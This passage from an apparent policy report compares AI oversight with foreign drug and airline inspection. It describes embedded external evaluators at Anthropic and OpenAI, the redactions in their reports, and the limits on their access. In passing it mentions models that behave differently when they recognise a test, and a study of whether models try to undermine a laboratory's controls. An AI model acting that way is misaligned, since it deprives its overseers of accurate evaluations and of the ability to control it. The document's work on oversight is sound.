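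The answer would be to admit such a developer individually after an inspection, much as the United States later admitted individual shipments of shrimp. That would weaken governments' incentive to earn the national certificate, since their best companies would no longer need it. Trager and colleagues see a similar risk if the organisation or a leading country monitors foreign companies directly. Governments could instead invoke the security exception, but a WTO panel held in 2019 that panels may review its use.

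Retaliation would also be likely, and the airline emissions dispute suggests that threats from several large economies can make even the EU retreat. Joint action offers some protection, because a government would have to retaliate against many countries at once. But the United States and China have nearly all the frontier developers. If either stayed out, members would have to give up most of the best models or exempt them, as the FDA did with Intas's medicines. The proposal would give countries with advanced AI industries more say in running the organisation, which might persuade them to join but would also let them soften the standards.

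### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

No government has adopted the proposal, but since late 2026 some outsiders have been working inside frontier laboratories under contract. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two reasons why such access matters. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, too late to catch the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

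METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a first trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models. That autumn several companies signed a White House accord promising to work with independent evaluators, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access".

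Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment from Anthropic and no donations from AI companies or their staff, but that critics still see a conflict of interest in the arrangement.

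The first results came in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

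A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. A week later White (2026), who runs the company's British and Irish business, declined to provide the full report because the redacted information could help other developers. She accepted that this made it hard for others to check METR's work. The committee has no power over Anthropic's sales in Britain, so it could do little except ask again. The European Commission could demand the same report, at least where it concerns models on sale in Europe, and fine the company for refusing.

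OpenAI's terms are narrower. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this is not "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request to see more. Transluce can examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will, however, receive the full findings.

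Six people from Apollo Research have four months to study a wider subject, which includes whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they may say so. METR is studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

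These evaluators can see things that the AI Office can't, because the Office has no right to enter a laboratory in San Francisco. But the evaluators can't fine anyone, and a company can decline to renew their contracts. FDA inspectors have both access and leverage, because a factory that turns them away loses its American sales.

### What would carry over to AI

A regulator could make access for independent evaluators a condition of sale, as California does for pork by requiring certifiers to visit pig barns. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint experts to evaluate a model, but it does not place them inside the developer's laboratory.

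Drug inspectors know where to go, because foreign plants that supply the United States must register with the FDA. Large AI data centres are also easy to find, but visiting one would show an inspector very little. The useful evidence is in test records, internal messages and the models themselves, so an inspector needs access to the company's systems and employees who will talk. One advantage over drug inspection is that an inspector could read the logs every day without travelling. However, the company would still control that access, and it could keep its most sensitive project on a separate network.

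Inspectors also need a standard. They hold drug factories to good manufacturing practice and aviation authorities to ICAO's rules, which Mexico had already accepted. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Without such standards, two honest evaluators could visit the same laboratory and disagree about whether it passed.

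Cooperation from the home government is the feature of drug and airline inspection least likely to carry over to AI. The FDA uses reports from foreign regulators it trusts, and Mexico accepted the FAA's help because it wanted to regain its safety rating. California and New York have no duty to share what they learn about internal use with Brussels, and the US federal government has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. If an American order forbade companies to admit European inspectors, a developer would be unable to obey both governments. The airline law that President Obama signed in 2012 could have put airlines in the same position.

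Better access wouldn't always change a company's decision either. The hypothetical developer refused to delay its research because the delay would cost more than the maximum fine and a year's exclusion together. Even if an on-site inspector made detection almost certain, the developer would still do better to refuse. Inspection helps most with rules that cost little to follow and are easy to break unnoticed, such as requirements to isolate a test environment or keep monitoring switched on.

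Substitutes are easier to find for AI than for cisplatin if the regulator acts against one developer at a time. If the Commission barred one American company's new model, a hospital in Lyon could switch to a rival's model or run an open one within weeks. If it barred all American models because the US government wouldn't cooperate, the hospital would have to choose between Mistral and Chinese developers, and the Commission would soon face requests for exemptions.
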